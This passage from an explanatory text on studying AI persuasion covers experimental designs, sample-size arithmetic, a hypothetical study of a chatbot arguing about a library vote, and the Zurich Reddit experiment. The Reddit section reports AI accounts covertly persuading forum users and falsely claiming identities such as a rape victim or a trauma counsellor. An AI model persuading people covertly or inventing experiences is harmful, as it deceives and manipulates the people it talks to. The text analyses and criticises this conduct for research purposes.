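The designs so far assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Chen and Yang found that students passed on what they had learned, though the effect was small. To measure this spillover, researchers can randomise groups, such as districts or clusters of friends, instead of individuals.

Researchers could randomly assign districts to three groups, then offer an assistant to none, a quarter or three-quarters of the residents, also chosen at random. They could measure spillover by comparing residents who were not offered the assistant in the three-quarters districts with residents of districts where nobody was offered it. Comparing official results across the three groups would show the effect on the vote itself, which no survey can measure.

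This assumes that influence stays within the district. Online it often won't, because people have friends elsewhere. The design also needs far more people, since residents of the same district tend to resemble each other. With $m$ people per district, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between districts. With 1,000 people in each of 100 districts and a $\rho$ of just 0.01, the factor is about 11, and 100,000 people provide as much information as 9,100 people randomised individually.

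### One design for a chatbot

Suppose a university and an AI company want to know whether an assistant could influence a local vote on borrowing money for a new library. They could combine these designs as follows:

1. **Baseline.** The researchers recruit people from voter files, obtain their consent and ask for their views on many local issues, including the library.
2. **Access.** Chance decides who gets a free subscription to the assistant before the vote and who gets it afterwards. The share who get it early varies randomly between districts.
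3. **Topic.** Chance decides whose assistant may raise the library and whose may discuss it only if asked. A separate program, which has no information about a person's group, identifies the moments when the assistant would raise it and logs them for everyone with access.
4. **Argument.** If the assistant may raise the library, chance decides whether it summarises both sides, argues for the plan or argues against it. Equal numbers get each side, so that the study doesn't favour either.
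5. **Comprehension.** A random quarter of each group takes a short quiz about the plan. The quiz might make people think harder about the library, so the others don't take it.
6. **Attitudes.** Everyone answers a survey on many local issues that looks unrelated to the assistant, which makes people less likely to give the answer they think the researchers want. The consent form mentions that surveys may arrive under other names. Questions about whether the assistant seemed biased come last.
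7. **Action.** The researchers link participants to official turnout records and ask how people voted.

Each question then has its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does having the assistant change anything? | People with access whose assistant doesn't raise the library, and people without access |
| How often does the topic come up? | Logs of everyone with access |
| Does raising the topic matter by itself? | Balanced summary and topic not raised, among flagged people |
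| Does a one-sided argument persuade people? | Each side's argument and the balanced summary, among flagged people |
| Do people understand the information? | Quiz scores with the balanced summary and with the topic not raised, among flagged people who took the quiz |
| Does the quiz change opinions? | People who took the quiz and people who didn't, within each group |
| Do people notice the persuasion? | Ratings of bias after a one-sided argument and after the balanced summary |
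| Does persuasion change turnout? | Official records for the same groups |
| Do people influence others? | People without access in districts with many subscriptions and in districts with none |

A person is "flagged" if the program identified at least one moment to bring up the library. All the assistants with access behave identically until the first such moment, so the flagged people in each group are alike on average. Selecting people by how they responded to the argument would bring back the bias from post-treatment checks.

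### How many people it takes

A common standard is to recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With two equal groups, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of 0.36, like that of the open conversation about basic income, needs about 120 people per group. The covert assistant's effect of 0.034 needs about 13,600.

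A baseline survey can greatly reduce the number of people needed. In the eight-week experiment, comparing 1,154 people with 1,412 would ordinarily give a standard error of about 0.040 standard deviations, but the reported standard error was 0.018. If the index of opinions had a standard deviation of 1, this implies that the baseline measures removed about 79% of the variance. The number needed per group then falls from 13,600 to about 2,800.

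The experiment had fewer than half that many per group. If the true effect is exactly 0.034, a repeat of the same size would give a significant result on a two-sided test slightly less than half the time.

If the balanced summary in the library study raised the share of correct quiz answers from 40% to 60%, about 100 quiz-takers per group would be enough to detect it. Detecting a 1-point rise in turnout from 60% would take nearly 38,000 people per group. At the eight-week experiment's rate of about one participant for every 1,600 people invited, recruiting both groups would require about 120 million invitations. A university can test comprehension and attitudes by itself, but to test turnout it would probably need help from a company that already has the users.

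### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich studied AI persuasion without asking anyone's consent, using AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft, describes randomly assigning each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first used only the post. The second also used the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas. The AI produced 16 candidate replies for each post, and a language model chose which one to publish.

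The replies won deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, respectively, compared with 3% for human replies. That is three to six times the human rate, according to the draft, but the team had not randomised whether a person or an AI replied. People chose which posts to answer, and their replies weren't picked as the best of 16 drafts, as the AI's were. The team also didn't randomly leave some posts without an AI reply. Someone who gave the AI a delta might otherwise have given one to another user, so the experiment can't show that the AI changed any additional minds.

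The random assignment supports comparisons between the three kinds of reply. Personal information made no clear difference, and the model trained on successful replies did worse. These comparisons are uncertain because the team dropped posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. If some kinds of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the posts left in each group may not be comparable.

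A delta is a public action by someone who wasn't paid to take part, so in that respect the study was more realistic than most. But giving one takes little effort, and the draft reports no later check on whether the person still held the new view.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They used a language model to label the comments and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43% of them. Because an AI wrote the comments, these claims were false. The released data don't show which kind of reply each comment was, so outsiders can't work out how much of the persuasion came from invented experiences rather than arguments.

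### Why people condemned it

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in an April 2025 post (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). They listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also objected that the researchers had profiled users and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Ho (2025) reports that the commission had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

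Some critics worried about the forum as well as the individual participants. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people there would still trust that they were talking to humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, told Horizons that research participants provide a service and so must be told about even small risks.

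The researchers replied that they could not feasibly have run the study if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

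The team could have asked people in advance whether they would accept some unlabelled AI replies over the next six months, and then waited before posting any. That would have avoided labelling every comment, which, as the team rightly said, would have changed what they were measuring. They could also have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused. In that case, the team could have set up a separate forum with volunteers. A separate forum would have been slower and less realistic, but it's hard to see why that would justify experimenting on people without their consent. The team could also have tested whether an AI can argue well without inventing a rape survivor.

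### What disclosure costs

Participants can consent to a study without knowing everything about it. In the experiments described earlier, Velez and colleagues didn't name the topic of the persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't reveal whether a partner was human. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving.

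Each of these safeguards makes a study less realistic. Correcting a false belief prevents researchers from measuring how long it would have lasted. Asking for consent changes who takes part, since many people decline or never reply. Disclosure can put people on their guard. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, a specific warning about AI persuasion roughly halved the persuasion's effect, though a line in a consent form weeks earlier probably does much less.

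Researchers could test whether telling participants more about the persuasion changes the results. They could write two consent forms, both detailed enough to be ethical but one more detailed than the other, and randomly assign participants to one of them. If the persuasion had similar effects in both groups, worries about realism would be a weak argument against fuller disclosure.

Individual consent may not be enough on a forum, where an experiment also affects people who only read the discussion. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include community consultation and explicit bans on impersonation.

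### What outsiders need from companies

Outside researchers can already check a chatbot for slant by sending it the same questions repeatedly, which Velez and colleagues recommend. This reveals what the chatbot writes, but not who reads it or whether it changes their minds. To run something like the library study on a commercial chatbot, researchers would need several things from the company:

- **Random assignment within the product.** Only the company can give consenting users different versions of the assistant they normally use, or leave a feature switched off for a holdout.
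- **A log made at the time.** For each participant, it should record the assigned group, the model and instructions in use, and when the topic came up or would have. Researchers usually can't reconstruct this later.
- **Linked records without names.** An independent organisation could match the company's logs to surveys and turnout records, then remove the names. Researchers would see that a conversation concerned the library, but not the conversation itself.
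- **A way to check the labels.** If software decides which conversations are political, researchers need a random sample from users who have agreed to share them, so that they can estimate how often it is wrong.
- **Freedom to publish.** The company could check a paper for private information, but not block a result it dislikes.

Logging on this scale is feasible. By 2016, Google was recording more than 100 million flags a day for Johnson and colleagues' method. A chatbot company would also have to pay to check when the assistant would have raised a topic, but a small model could probably do this cheaply.

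A company might reasonably refuse to let its assistant argue for one side of a real vote, even with users' consent. But it could randomise decisions it has to make anyway, such as whether users who ask about a ballot measure get a summary of both sides or a link to the official voter guide.
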